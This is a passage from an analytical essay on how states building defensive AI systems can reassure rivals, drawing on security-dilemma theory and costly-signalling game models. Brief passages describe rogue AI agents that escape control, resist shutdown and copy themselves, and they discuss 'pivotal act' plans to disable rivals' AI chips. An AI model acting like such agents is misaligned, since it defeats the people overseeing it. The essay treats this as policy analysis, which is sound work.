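# Reassuring Rivals That a Defensive AI Buildup Is Defensive

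## Why a defensive AI system can look like a threat

States have often built defences that their neighbours took for preparations to attack. Navies and missile defences had this effect, and powerful artificial intelligence (AI) may have it too. A government that fears cyberattack, engineered disease or AI systems that escape human control has good reason to build AI strong enough to stop them. But its rivals see that such AI could stop many other things, perhaps including their own armed forces. A state that builds AI for defence will therefore need to provide a good deal of *reassurance*, which is action meant to convince a rival that the state will not attack or coerce it.

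A *stabilization system* is a set of AI services that a state or coalition deploys to detect and stop catastrophic threats. A coalition of states might run three such services. The first finds and patches flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and power grids. The second checks synthetic DNA orders and samples from clinics and sewage works for signs of a dangerous pathogen. The third looks for rogue AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps and that no one controls any longer, and disables them wherever they are running. All three guard against dangers that the coalition's rivals also face.

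None of this requires a single machine that runs everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the technologist Eric Drexler described how AI could exceed human ability at task after task while remaining a collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded time and resources. His main example is a translation system, which might know a great deal of history, chemistry and human psychology but would only turn one string of text into another. Some services would be agents, but people would choose high-level strategy from options the system offered. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, likewise treats intelligence as a resource that people steer.

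In Drexler's account, humans remain in charge rather than AI. He said in the talk that he worried less about whether organisations would make aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves had acceptable goals. A rival government will immediately see that this worry applies to the state building the defensive system.

Other writers on AI safety have discussed a far more abrupt step, the *pivotal act*. Arbital's *Pivotal act* describes this as a beneficial event that settles the contest over advanced AI or makes a good outcome drastically more likely. In the stock example, the first team with a controllable advanced AI uses it to destroy the specialised chips (GPUs) that everyone else's AI depends on. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a critical essay, describes the view behind such plans, which is that a team with safe AI should shut down all other projects by force, though not necessarily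 by violence. The essay argues that this conclusion harms the institutions that adopt it. Some of the harm comes before anyone acts because, as *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* points out, a laboratory that intends to destroy the world's GPUs will frighten everyone who owns them.

The coalition in the example has no such plan. It wants standing services and would be content for other countries' AI to flourish. But the power to disable a rogue agent on any computer in the world is nearly the same as the power to disable any AI project in the world, and it is hard to tell from an announcement which one a coalition is building. A rival that hears of the system learns that the coalition expects to reach into foreign computers before the rival has anything comparable, and that the coalition will decide which programs count as rogue. Keeping the system secret might be worse, because a rival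 that discovers it through spies will ask why the coalition hid it. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that others may see aggression in what one side regards as reasonable hedging.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this predicament the *security dilemma*, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard treatment. Jervis remarks that the dilemma is rare in private life, since a householder who bars the windows alarms only criminals. Britain faced it between the world wars and for a long time before. It needed a navy that could keep the shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever its government intended.

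A state's safety can itself alarm other states. Jervis argues that if a state becomes invulnerable because it is stronger than the others, they have little leverage to keep it cooperative. He thinks it best for a state to be able to survive being cheated but to suffer in the long run if cooperation collapses. A stabilization system that worked perfectly might remove that long-run vulnerability. The coalition would have little to fear from sabotage or disease, and so less to lose from a quarrel with countries still exposed to both.

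Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two questions. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis splits this question into two parts. Whether a dollar spent on defence offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attacking forces drives arms races. Whether it is better to strike first, given the forces both sides already have, determines how dangerous a crisis becomes.

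The other question is whether observers can tell offence and defence apart. If the weapons that protect a state cannot be used to attack, it can arm as heavily as it likes without frightening peaceful neighbours. Diplomats argued over this distinction between the world wars. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain held that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that some weapons clearly belonged in one category or the other, even if no one could draw an exact line between them. Jervis agrees more with Simon. He argues that few weapons are useful only for attack, but some, such as fixed forts, are almost entirely defensive, and for the rest one can ask which use is the main one.

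The two questions give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises reward whoever strikes first | A security dilemma exists, but states can often find security policies that are compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and others get warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors give themselves away |

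The coalition's services belong in different cells of the table. DNA screening comes close to the doubly stable cell, because a filter that refuses dangerous orders at home cannot cross a border, and Jervis treats that kind of immobility as the clearest mark of pure defence. Patched software is similarly defensive, but the skill used to find the flaws can also be used to attack. It is also unclear whether that skill favours attackers or defenders. An intruder needs only one flaw while the defender must close them all, but the defender can search the full source code before release. Patching therefore belongs in the upper row, where offence and defence are hard to distinguish, and it may move from left to right, towards defensive advantage, as the technology matures.

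The disabling service is dangerous in two ways. It has to enter computers that its owner does not control and overcome resistance there, and it probably has to do so by surprise, because an agent that knew the method could guard against it. Jervis remarks that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A rival has no reason to average the danger across the three services, so it will judge the whole system by this one.

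States' beliefs about a technology matter as much as the technology itself. On Jervis's reading, military technology before 1914 favoured defence, and the European powers could have been doubly safe if they had understood this. They believed it favoured offence, so they piled up arms and rushed to mobilise. Nobody can yet say with confidence which of the two AI will favour, and *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives reasons to expect the uncertainty to last. The paper also predicts a rough order in which capabilities will arrive. Provably secure software comes early, followed by tools for verified transparency, then vast productive capacity, and finally the mass deployment of defences that outsiders can verify as defensive. If that order is right, the coalition will have formidable AI for some time before it can build the defences that would prove its good intentions.

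### Three doubts

A rival has three doubts about such a system: what it can do now, how fast its owner could convert it to attack, and what a stronger owner will want. Engineers might one day be able to establish what a system does and how hard it is to alter, but not what a government will want in ten years. Jervis argues more generally that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to it.

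Missile defence shows why even present capability is hard to judge. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear missiles and its adversary builds a shield that can stop 40. If the state fires all 300, 260 get through and the shield is nearly worthless. But if the adversary strikes first and destroys 270 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the 30 that remain. Whether the shield is a threat therefore depends on what other weapons its owner has and who strikes first. Because a shield could block retaliation in this way, Jervis classes the defence of cities as predominantly offensive between nuclear powers, while some arms controllers of his day favoured defences that covered missile fields and so kept retaliation possible. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s faced the same objection.

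The coalition's patching service can seem threatening for some of the same reasons a shield can. If a rival relies partly on cyberattacks to retaliate against aggression, it loses that option when the coalition's networks become impenetrable. Even if the rival believes the patches themselves are harmless, it may worry that the coalition will act more aggressively once it no longer fears cyber retaliation.

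The worry that a defensive system could be converted to attack is strongest for a model that finds software flaws. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and then builds an input that makes it fail, because an unconfirmed guess wastes the repair team's time. An attacker does the same work up to this point. The defender then writes a patch, while the attacker turns the input into a way to break in. Engineers call such technology *dual use*, and a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws measures its usefulness for both defense and attack.

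Rivals also run much of the same software, so a flaw that the coalition finds in its own hospitals' systems often exists in its rivals' hospitals too. Publishing a patch reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the patch closely, which endangers everyone who is slow to install it. At any time, the coalition will know of flaws that it has not yet repaired, and outsiders cannot see whether it is repairing them or saving them for an attack.

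Jervis expected states to get warning of aggression because offensive weapons take time to procure and are hard to disguise. But converting a flaw-finding service to offense might take only a new instruction to machines that are already running. States also know that an intruder can stay hidden for a long time. In the operation known as Volt Typhoon, which came to light in 2023, Chinese teams had been inside critical American infrastructure undetected for years, according to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*.

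The coalition cannot simply renounce the offensive half of the work, because it needs that work to test its own defenses. Jervis saw a similar problem with submarines that carry nuclear missiles. They deter attack and are poorly suited to starting a war, so a peaceful state might consider forgoing research into hunting them, but it needs some of that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe. The coalition's need is even greater with software, because it cannot know that a network is secure until somebody competent has tried to break in.

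That leaves the disabling service, which raises all of these doubts. Calling an agent "rogue" is a judgement that technical signs will not always support. An agent that hides from outsiders, resists being shut down and copies itself to new machines might have escaped from a laboratory, or it might be a rival's military system working as its makers intended. A tool that can defeat one can probably defeat the other without modification, so only the owner's restraint protects the rival. Some designers hope to build restraint into the technology, as with *active shields*, weapons that can act only against aggression. Without such a limit, the rival must rely on its beliefs about the coalition's governments, including those not yet elected. Jervis described the Soviet position in the 1970s similarly. American planners wanted the ability to fight a limited nuclear war, and even if Moscow trusted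 the administration then in office not to exploit it, no one could guarantee that later ones would not.

Rivals also draw conclusions from quantity. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted a heavy cruiser fleet 70 per cent the size of America's, but the Americans held out for 60 per cent. The Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference made it possible for America to attack, and that his public would suppose the Americans wanted to keep that possibility. Rivals may likewise infer that a coalition wants the option to attack if it builds far more computing capacity than patching and screening seem to need. That inference may be wrong. Jervis thought such mistakes especially likely because states underestimate how much they menace others, an error that both the coalition and its rivals could make.

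### Decisive strategic advantage and preventive war

Ultimately, a rival fears that the other side will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the word "trampling" for a rival's worst fear, that the United States would use such a lead to end the rival's existence as an independent country.

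That prospect gives a weaker state a motive for *preventive war*, an attack launched now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. Preventive war differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes an enemy it believes is about to strike. Jervis recalls that Bismarck called preventive war suicide from fear of death, though Bismarck also said that no government which thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

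*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this logic to a race for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nuclear powers don't attack one another because each can retaliate. If one of them looks likely to acquire AI that could defeat the others' ability to retaliate, the others face a permanent loss of security. They must act before the system is finished, because afterwards they will have no effective means of doing so. Their natural targets are data centres and chip factories. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, perhaps even tactical nuclear ones, hoping to keep the war limited. The attack could still escalate into nuclear war, but a frightened government may prefer that risk to certain subordination.

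Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, and show that a race is very dangerous if those assumptions hold. They do not claim to show how likely such a war is, and Patell and Guest note that specialists disagree dramatically about this.

Patell and Guest list three things an adversary may be unsure about: whether AI can confer a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would then want to trample others. Suppose the adversary gives each a probability of one half, assuming the ones before it are true. It then sees a 12.5 per cent chance of losing its sovereignty if it does nothing. Suppose also that a war now would certainly prevent that loss, but would do the adversary a tenth as much harm as losing its sovereignty. On these invented figures, it attacks. If reassurance lowers the last estimate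 from a half to a quarter, the perceived risk falls to about 6 per cent and war becomes the worse option. In this example, reassurance can work without proving perfect goodwill, as long as it brings the perceived risk below 10 per cent. That risk falls further if the adversary expects to catch up before long.

Whether a decisive advantage is possible remains in dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Katzke and Futerman write that a decisive advantage would require a very rapid leap in military capability, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The leap would also have to break nuclear deterrence.

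The condition about deterrence is hard to meet because, as Patell and Guest stress, the attacker must push the expected harm from retaliation below the level of disaster, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If a rival has 100 retaliatory weapons, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one independently, the chance that at least one survives is still about 63 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a single flaw in a command network might disable many weapons at once, but an attacker can hardly test for that beforehand. The sceptics have the stronger argument about any sudden, confident bid for dominance.

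This offers a rival limited comfort, because it cannot inspect the coalition's most secret programmes and could lose everything if it wrongly assumes it is safe. Patell and Guest therefore base their case on perception, arguing that adversaries who believe in the threat may take extreme action even if the feat is impossible. A side that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing might consider nuclear options. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes one, a high-altitude burst off the coast whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. The government that ordered it would risk retaliation in kind.

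### Whose system is it?

In the United States, companies seem to have a stronger ability and motive to build powerful AI than the government does. Patell and Guest give several reasons why this may not reassure other countries, even though a software firm has no army. Governments buy from firms, as the Pentagon did in 2025 when it made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments may also draw closer to the firms as the technology grows in importance. And rivals may believe that a firm is closely tied to its government when it has hardly any tie. When DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently connected its abilities with the power of the American state.

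American statements have given foreign planners little reason to treat privately owned AI companies as separate from the state. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI. That year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman write that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

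Ties between AI laboratories and governments make it harder to reassure rivals. A laboratory can promise that only defenders will use its flaw-finding model, but it cannot promise what a government will do after buying or seizing the model. Rivals will also ask whether a government's promise not to attack covers software on a company's servers.

### What reassurance is, and what it is not

Deterrence works by threatening to make a rival suffer if it attacks. This can hold back a rival that hopes to gain from war. It does much less to hold back one that fears what will happen if it waits, because each addition to the coalition's strength makes waiting look worse. Deterrence also needs to include some reassurance, since a rival that expects ruin either way has no reason for restraint.

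Arms control means limits that both sides accept, usually by negotiation. It can reassure rivals, and Jervis thinks a ban on offensive weapons is the obvious agreement when those weapons are easy to recognise. But a state can also reassure rivals on its own, without a treaty and without giving up the capability in question. Patell and Guest examine this kind of restraint. They ask how the United States might convince others that it would not trample them even if it acquired AI that could, and they leave aside proposals to preserve a balance of AI power or to refrain from building superintelligence. The distinction matters to the coalition because it wants to keep its patching and screening at full strength.

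Critics may call this appeasement, meaning yielding to a rival's demands to keep the peace. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would reassure rivals for its own benefit. It would lower the risk of a ruinous war by giving up the option of dominating its adversaries, which it may not want anyway. During the Cold War, it sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This answer works if the rival is frightened but fails if the rival is greedy, and the two can look the same from outside. British leaders of the 1930s, influenced by their view of how the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances. Jervis, a leading theorist of why frightened states arm, judged that this policy helped destroy Europe.

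## What makes a signal of peaceful intent believable

From outside, a peaceful coalition can look much like an aggressive one. Either would call its AI services defensive and want the rival to stay calm until they were built. This raises the question of why the rival should believe anything the coalition tells it. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* treats a general version of this question as the central puzzle of persuasion, and two of the solutions it describes are relevant to the coalition. The speaker and the listener may share an interest, or some messages may be easier to send for a speaker who really has good news.

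### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive state can make it as easily as a peaceful one. For example, the coalition might announce that its disabling service will never enter a foreign army's computers. A coalition that planned to enter them would make the same announcement, so the rival learns almost nothing from it.

Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides want similar things. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits this result to Crawford and Sobel, whose model showed that communication can be more precise when the players' interests are closer. If the coalition warns that a rogue agent is spreading through power grids in both countries, the rival has some reason to believe the warning, because the coalition would gain little from a false alarm. A promise not to dominate the rival is much harder to believe,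 because an aggressive coalition would gain a great deal from having that promise trusted.

Trager also describes Battaglini's result that when talks cover several issues and more than one sender speaks, the listener can sometimes learn everything. This never happens when talks cover a single issue. A rival might therefore learn more by questioning several coalition members about their computing capacity and military plans than by listening to one spokesman, though not if the members have agreed on a story beforehand.

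Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk but don't dismiss them. If American officials stressed the same aims year after year, an adversary might find the more benign interpretation slightly more plausible. Diplomats can also point to benefits that the adversary would share, such as the eradication of a disease. But a government that fears for its sovereignty will want better evidence than assurances.

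### Separating and pooling

A *costly signal* is an action that informs a rival because an aggressive state would find it harder or less attractive to take than a peaceful one would. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal can be credible even if an honest state loses nothing by sending it, provided that a dishonest state would lose a great deal.

Game theorists call a state's hidden aims its *type*. An outcome is *separating* if peaceful and aggressive types act differently, so the rival can tell them apart by watching. It is *pooling* if both act the same way, so the rival's beliefs don't change. In intermediate cases, aggressive states copy peaceful ones only some of the time.

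An example with invented numbers shows how much copying of a signal a rival can tolerate. Suppose the rival loses 100 if the coalition dominates it and 20 if it starts a war now, and that war would reliably prevent domination. The rival fights if it puts the chance that the coalition is aggressive above 0.2, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 20. Its initial estimate is 0.3, so without a signal its expected loss from waiting is 30, and it fights.

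Suppose that 70 of 100 coalitions are peaceful, 30 are aggressive, and every peaceful one sends a signal. If 15 of the aggressive ones copy it, the rival sees 85 signals, of which 15 are false. The chance that a given sender is aggressive is then about 0.18, and the rival waits. If 20 copy it, the chance is about 0.22, and the rival fights. If each aggressive coalition copies the signal with probability q, the rival puts the chance that a sender is aggressive at 0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7), which is at most 0.2 when q is at most about 0.58.

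A signal can prevent a war even if more than half of aggressive states would fake it. But a peaceful coalition can't choose that share. An aggressive government will copy the signal whenever it gains by doing so, and if the signal requires so little sacrifice that one such government would copy it, most of them probably would.

The rival's decision also depends on how powerful it expects the technology to be. In the calculation so far, an aggressive coalition was certain to be able to dominate. If the rival thinks there is only an even chance of this, its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15. That is less than the 20 it would lose by fighting, so it holds off even without a signal. It would fight only if it put the chance of aggression above 0.4. A peaceful government that boasts about the decisive power of its future AI loses this advantage.

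### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that they will suffer later if they don't follow through. The usual penalty is an *audience cost*, the punishment that voters or other onlookers impose on a leader who breaks his word. Leaders can also *sink costs* by spending at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

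Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that tied hands and sunk costs differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | *Sunk cost*: the coalition scraps a finished data centre | *Reducible cost*: the coalition deposits AI chips abroad and gets them back if it attacks nobody |
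| **Paid later** | *Installment cost*: the coalition leaves some of its computing capacity idle every year | *Tied hands*: leaders promise never to disable foreign military systems, and lose office if they break the promise |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. He gives $384 million as the total cost of building special weapons storage at existing airbases, and estimates that one NATO base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. The upkeep signals commitment only if observers expect it to continue. Similarly, the coalition could switch its idle computers back on, so its promise to leave them idle might need to be backed by some penalty for breaking it (tying hands).

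Quek devised the concept of reducible costs to explain threats. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also announced that the United States had evacuated the families of personnel at its Guantanamo base. The evacuation was an immediate burden, but it made the threat of war more believable because it would have reduced American losses in a war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that a state recovers its outlay by keeping the peace. A deposit held in escrow by an independent third party would work this way.

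Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, but it also improves a state's chances in a war. Scrapping a data centre is a sunk cost only to the extent that the coalition could rebuild it. If it couldn't rebuild for years, it would give up capability as well as money.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that a country had threatened war over territory and that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

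| Kind of cost | Average rating at no cost | At low cost | At high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low cost did not increase credibility. Only reducible costs increased it at each step. This is weak evidence that deposits are an especially efficient signal, because the wording alone seems to have shifted the ratings by more than a point. At zero cost, the four descriptions should mean much the same thing, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Reducible costs started with the lowest rating and ended level with tied hands at high cost. The experiment also concerned threats, and people may judge a promise of peace differently.

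### Taking a risk that an aggressive state would refuse

A state can also show its intentions by making itself vulnerable. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Trustworthy states should be more willing because they give up less by cooperating. Both types suffer when another state exploits their cooperation, but an untrustworthy state also gives up the chance to exploit others, which a trustworthy state does not want.

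For example, the coalition might find flaws in software that both sides use and disclose them to the rival. A peaceful coalition takes a risk by doing so, because the rival could use the flaws to attack before everyone has installed the patches. An aggressive coalition takes the same risk and also loses a weapon it hoped to use.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) present Kydd's model as a two-round game. In each round, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects against a cooperator. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it defects against a cooperator. Either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. All first-round payoffs are multiplied by a weight, α, because the stakes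 differ between rounds.

Whether cooperation in the first round reveals a state's intent depends on the size of that round, α. A hostile state that cooperates gives up α, whichever type it faces. In return, it may fool a benign partner into trusting it in the second round, which is worth 2. If each side thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is benign, the deception is worth 2/3 on average, so a hostile state has reason to fake cooperation if α is below 2/3. If α is above 2, even a benign state finds cooperation too risky. Between those values, benign states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so the first round reveals each state's type. Kydd concludes that such a range exists at every level of initial trust.

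Yoder and Haynes tried the game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. The software paired players at random, gave each the payoffs of a benign or hostile type, and told them the odds that the other player was benign. After the first round, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

Kydd's mechanism did operate. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals, and when it was worth twice as much they sent nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less than the theory predicted. When players started with only a one-third chance of meeting a benign partner, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs still ended in conflict, even at intermediate stakes. Students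 playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for a government that fears for its survival, but distrust still caused a lot of conflict even with clear payoffs and perfectly visible actions.

Outside the laboratory, a state must also worry about third parties. Yoder points out that giving up weapons or foreign territory can weaken a peaceful state against enemies other than the one it is trying to reassure. It may therefore make only modest gestures, which an aggressive state can easily copy. Observers may also misjudge the motive for a gesture, and an aggressive state has good reason to encourage a charitable interpretation. For example, if the coalition offers the rival its DNA-screening tools, it may be showing respect for the rival's independence, or it may only want to keep epidemics away from its own population.

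### A model of a coming AI advantage

Patell and Guest adapt this kind of theory into a game about a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. The state in their game is the United States, but the coalition can take its place.

1. Chance makes the coalition either restrained or aggressive. The coalition knows its own type, while the rival knows only the odds.
2. The coalition chooses how large a signal to send.
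3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends and both sides lose the same amount.
4. If the rival waits, the coalition obtains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate. A restrained coalition gains nothing from dominating, while an aggressive one does. For the rival, domination is worse than war.

Suppose that each side loses 20 in a war, as in the earlier example, and that dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive coalition. The first kind of signal is a sunk cost, such as scrapping a data centre. A restrained coalition will give up at most 20 for a signal that prevents war, because avoiding the war is all it gains. An aggressive coalition will give up as much as 70, because it avoids the war and then dominates. It will therefore accept any loss that the restrained coalition would. Aggressive states always copy the signal,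 so q is 1, the rival's estimate stays at 0.3, and the rival fights.

This reverses the usual logic of costly signals, in which the honest sender has more to gain. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The coalition must bear them whether or not it dominates anyone, so they give it no reason to refrain from domination at the end.

Tied hands work differently because the coalition loses something only if it uses its advantage. If an aggressive coalition would gain 50 from dominance and forfeit 40, it would still come out 10 ahead, and the rival can work this out in advance. If the forfeit is 50 or more, even an aggressive coalition has nothing to gain from dominance and leaves the rival alone. The pledge therefore restrains it only if the forfeit, m, is at least as large as the gain from dominance, V<sub>D</sub> (V<sub>D</sub> ≤ m in Patell and Guest's notation). A reducible cost, such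 as a deposit, has to meet the same condition.

When a pledge works in this way, both types of coalition make it, an outcome called pooling. The rival never learns which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know, because the pledge changes what an aggressive coalition would want to do.

Patell and Guest also find a case in which tied hands would expose an aggressive state. The state must fear that the rival will catch up if left alone, and think this at least as bad as fighting now. The forfeit must also be at least as large as the gain from dominance plus the cost of war, or 70 in this example. The aggressive state would then rather fight than make the pledge, and its refusal would reveal its intent. This requires an odd combination of greed and anxiety, and the rival still gets a war with the aggressive type, though it avoids one with the restrained type.

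### When the signaller grows stronger or changes its mind

A forfeit as large as the gain from dominance would be hard to arrange even without AI. AI makes it harder because a penalty that would restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state far stronger (the *power shift problem*). Suppose the coalition deposits a sum equal to 5 per cent of its annual income, and AI then makes that income ten times larger. By the time the coalition is strong enough to dominate, the deposit would equal only half a per cent of its annual income.

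States usually have some reason to protect their reputation for keeping their word, because they will need one another's cooperation later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by breaking its word, since it might prefer being a prosperous and admired country to ruling the world as a tyrant. They doubt this alone would make its promises credible.

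Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when it comes from a rising state. Yoder explains that such a state has to cooperate while others are strong enough to punish it. If it has aggressive aims, it has a further reason to hide them, because discovery could bring opposition that stops its rise. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but some American observers noted that an ambitious China would have done so too, and Washington eventually hedged against it. Rivals could discount the restraint of a coalition approaching a decisive AI advantage for the same reason.

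Threats don't have this problem. If a rising state says it will fight over some territory, its growing strength makes the threat more believable, since it will be even readier to fight later. Yoder concludes that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve.

The *type shift problem* is that a state that is peaceful today may change its aims or leaders. Patell and Guest add to their model a probability p that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Even if the rival is sure the state is restrained now, it waits only if p is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from domination. With the figures used here, that is 20/100, or 0.2. A 5 per cent chance of such a change each year adds up to about 19 per cent over four years and 23 per cent over five. The rival would therefore wait if it expected the advantage to arrive in four years but fight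 if it expected it in five.

The coalition's intentions might also be more likely to change once it could dominate the world, which is when a change would matter most. Officials who have never had that chance may discover that they like the idea, and a rival may assume that they will. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence about what the coalition wants now.

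The formula for p assumes that a state that turns aggressive will go on to dominate, which is true if its earlier signal served only to show its good character. But a large enough forfeit would restrain an aggressive successor as well, so the coalition should prefer commitments that bind whoever is in office. The right size is hard to choose because a future government may value dominance much more than the present one can imagine. Yoder cites Fearon's related doubt that leaders can tie hands far into the future, since a commitment made over many years attaches less closely to the person who made it.

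### How much depends on the assumptions

Patell and Guest's formal model is deliberately severe. It assumes, for instance, that the coalition is certain to gain its advantage. If the chance is instead one half, an aggressive coalition expects to gain only 25 from waiting, so it will give up as much as 45 for a signal that prevents war. A restrained coalition will give up only 20, so sunk costs fail again. The uncertainty does help by making the rival less inclined to fight in the first place.

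A more important assumption is that war is equally harmful to everyone, which the model also builds in. If a restrained coalition expected to lose much more from war than an aggressive one did, it would be willing to send a signal that the aggressive one would refuse to copy. With the figures above, it would have to expect to lose more than 70 from a war in which the aggressive coalition would lose 20. Perhaps a government that cares deeply about its citizens would see war that way, but it would have to convince the rival of this, which brings back the original problem.

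The rival's losses may be smaller than the coalition's. If it could wreck the coalition's data centres by sabotage and lose only 5 by doing so, it would act whenever it put the chance of aggression above 0.05. Given its initial estimate of 0.3, a signal would reassure it only if fewer than about one in eight aggressive states copied the signal. Protecting data centres from sabotage might therefore prevent an attack as effectively as a better signal, though the rival might see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

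Finally, only the rival is uncertain in this model, but a real coalition would also have doubts about the rival. An honest state in the model loses nothing by committing to a penalty for aggression, because it never breaks its promise. In practice, a hostile rival might provoke it into a response that looked like aggression, or fake evidence of aggression, to trigger the penalty. The coalition also wouldn't know how frightened the rival was. Patell and Guest warn that a state may not find out until too late whether its commitments have persuaded anyone.

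Kydd's model has uncertainty on both sides but still reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Patell and Guest's game, mainly because the temptation comes earlier. A hostile state in Kydd's model can take something it wants in the first round, so it gives something up by holding back. In Patell and Guest's game, there is nothing to take until the end, so an aggressive state loses nothing by waiting.

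The two results are compatible. Kydd's mechanism works only if the early stakes are a sizeable fraction of the final ones. In the version that Yoder and Haynes use, with a one-third chance that the other side is benign, that fraction must be at least two thirds, and it is hard to think of a peacetime gesture worth two thirds of world dominance. Lower trust reduces the required stakes but leaves much less room for error. If the chance that the other side is benign is only 5 per cent, the first step must be worth between 10 and about 11 per cent of the final prize, and no government could measure the stakes that precisely.

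A series of steps might reassure rivals more than a single one, as long as each step would require an aggressive state to give up something it wants at the time. The coalition would have to start early, while it still depends on software flaws for an attack. Disclosing a valuable flaw then would be evidence of its intentions, but once it has AI that can find a thousand more in an afternoon, it would give up almost nothing by disclosing one.

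### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

Tied hands are among the few signals that remain credible in the model, so much depends on whether audiences would punish a government that broke a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Yoder writes that publics often care about their country's reputation for resolve and are more likely to punish concessions than shows of strength. He reports that experiments have found that audience costs are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent altogether.

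Other studies are more encouraging. Patell and Guest cite *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) for the claim that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more credible. They also cite *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025), which concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible.

Takei's conclusion need not contradict the experiments Yoder describes. Yoder mentions them when discussing domestic voters, while Takei's study, set in East Asia, concerns a state's reputation abroad. A leader might escape punishment at home and still lose the trust of other governments. But these findings concern ordinary international politics, where a state that breaks its word will need partners again, so they provide little evidence about a state strong enough to do without partners.

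Allies may be the most useful audience. If the coalition attacked a country that it had promised to leave alone, its own members might doubt its promises to them. They could leave, taking their data centres and chip factories with them. Yoder notes that such a threat works only if the allies matter to the state and have somewhere else to go. Members that relied on the coalition's AI to keep their hospitals and power grids running might be unable to leave.

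## One-sided restraint

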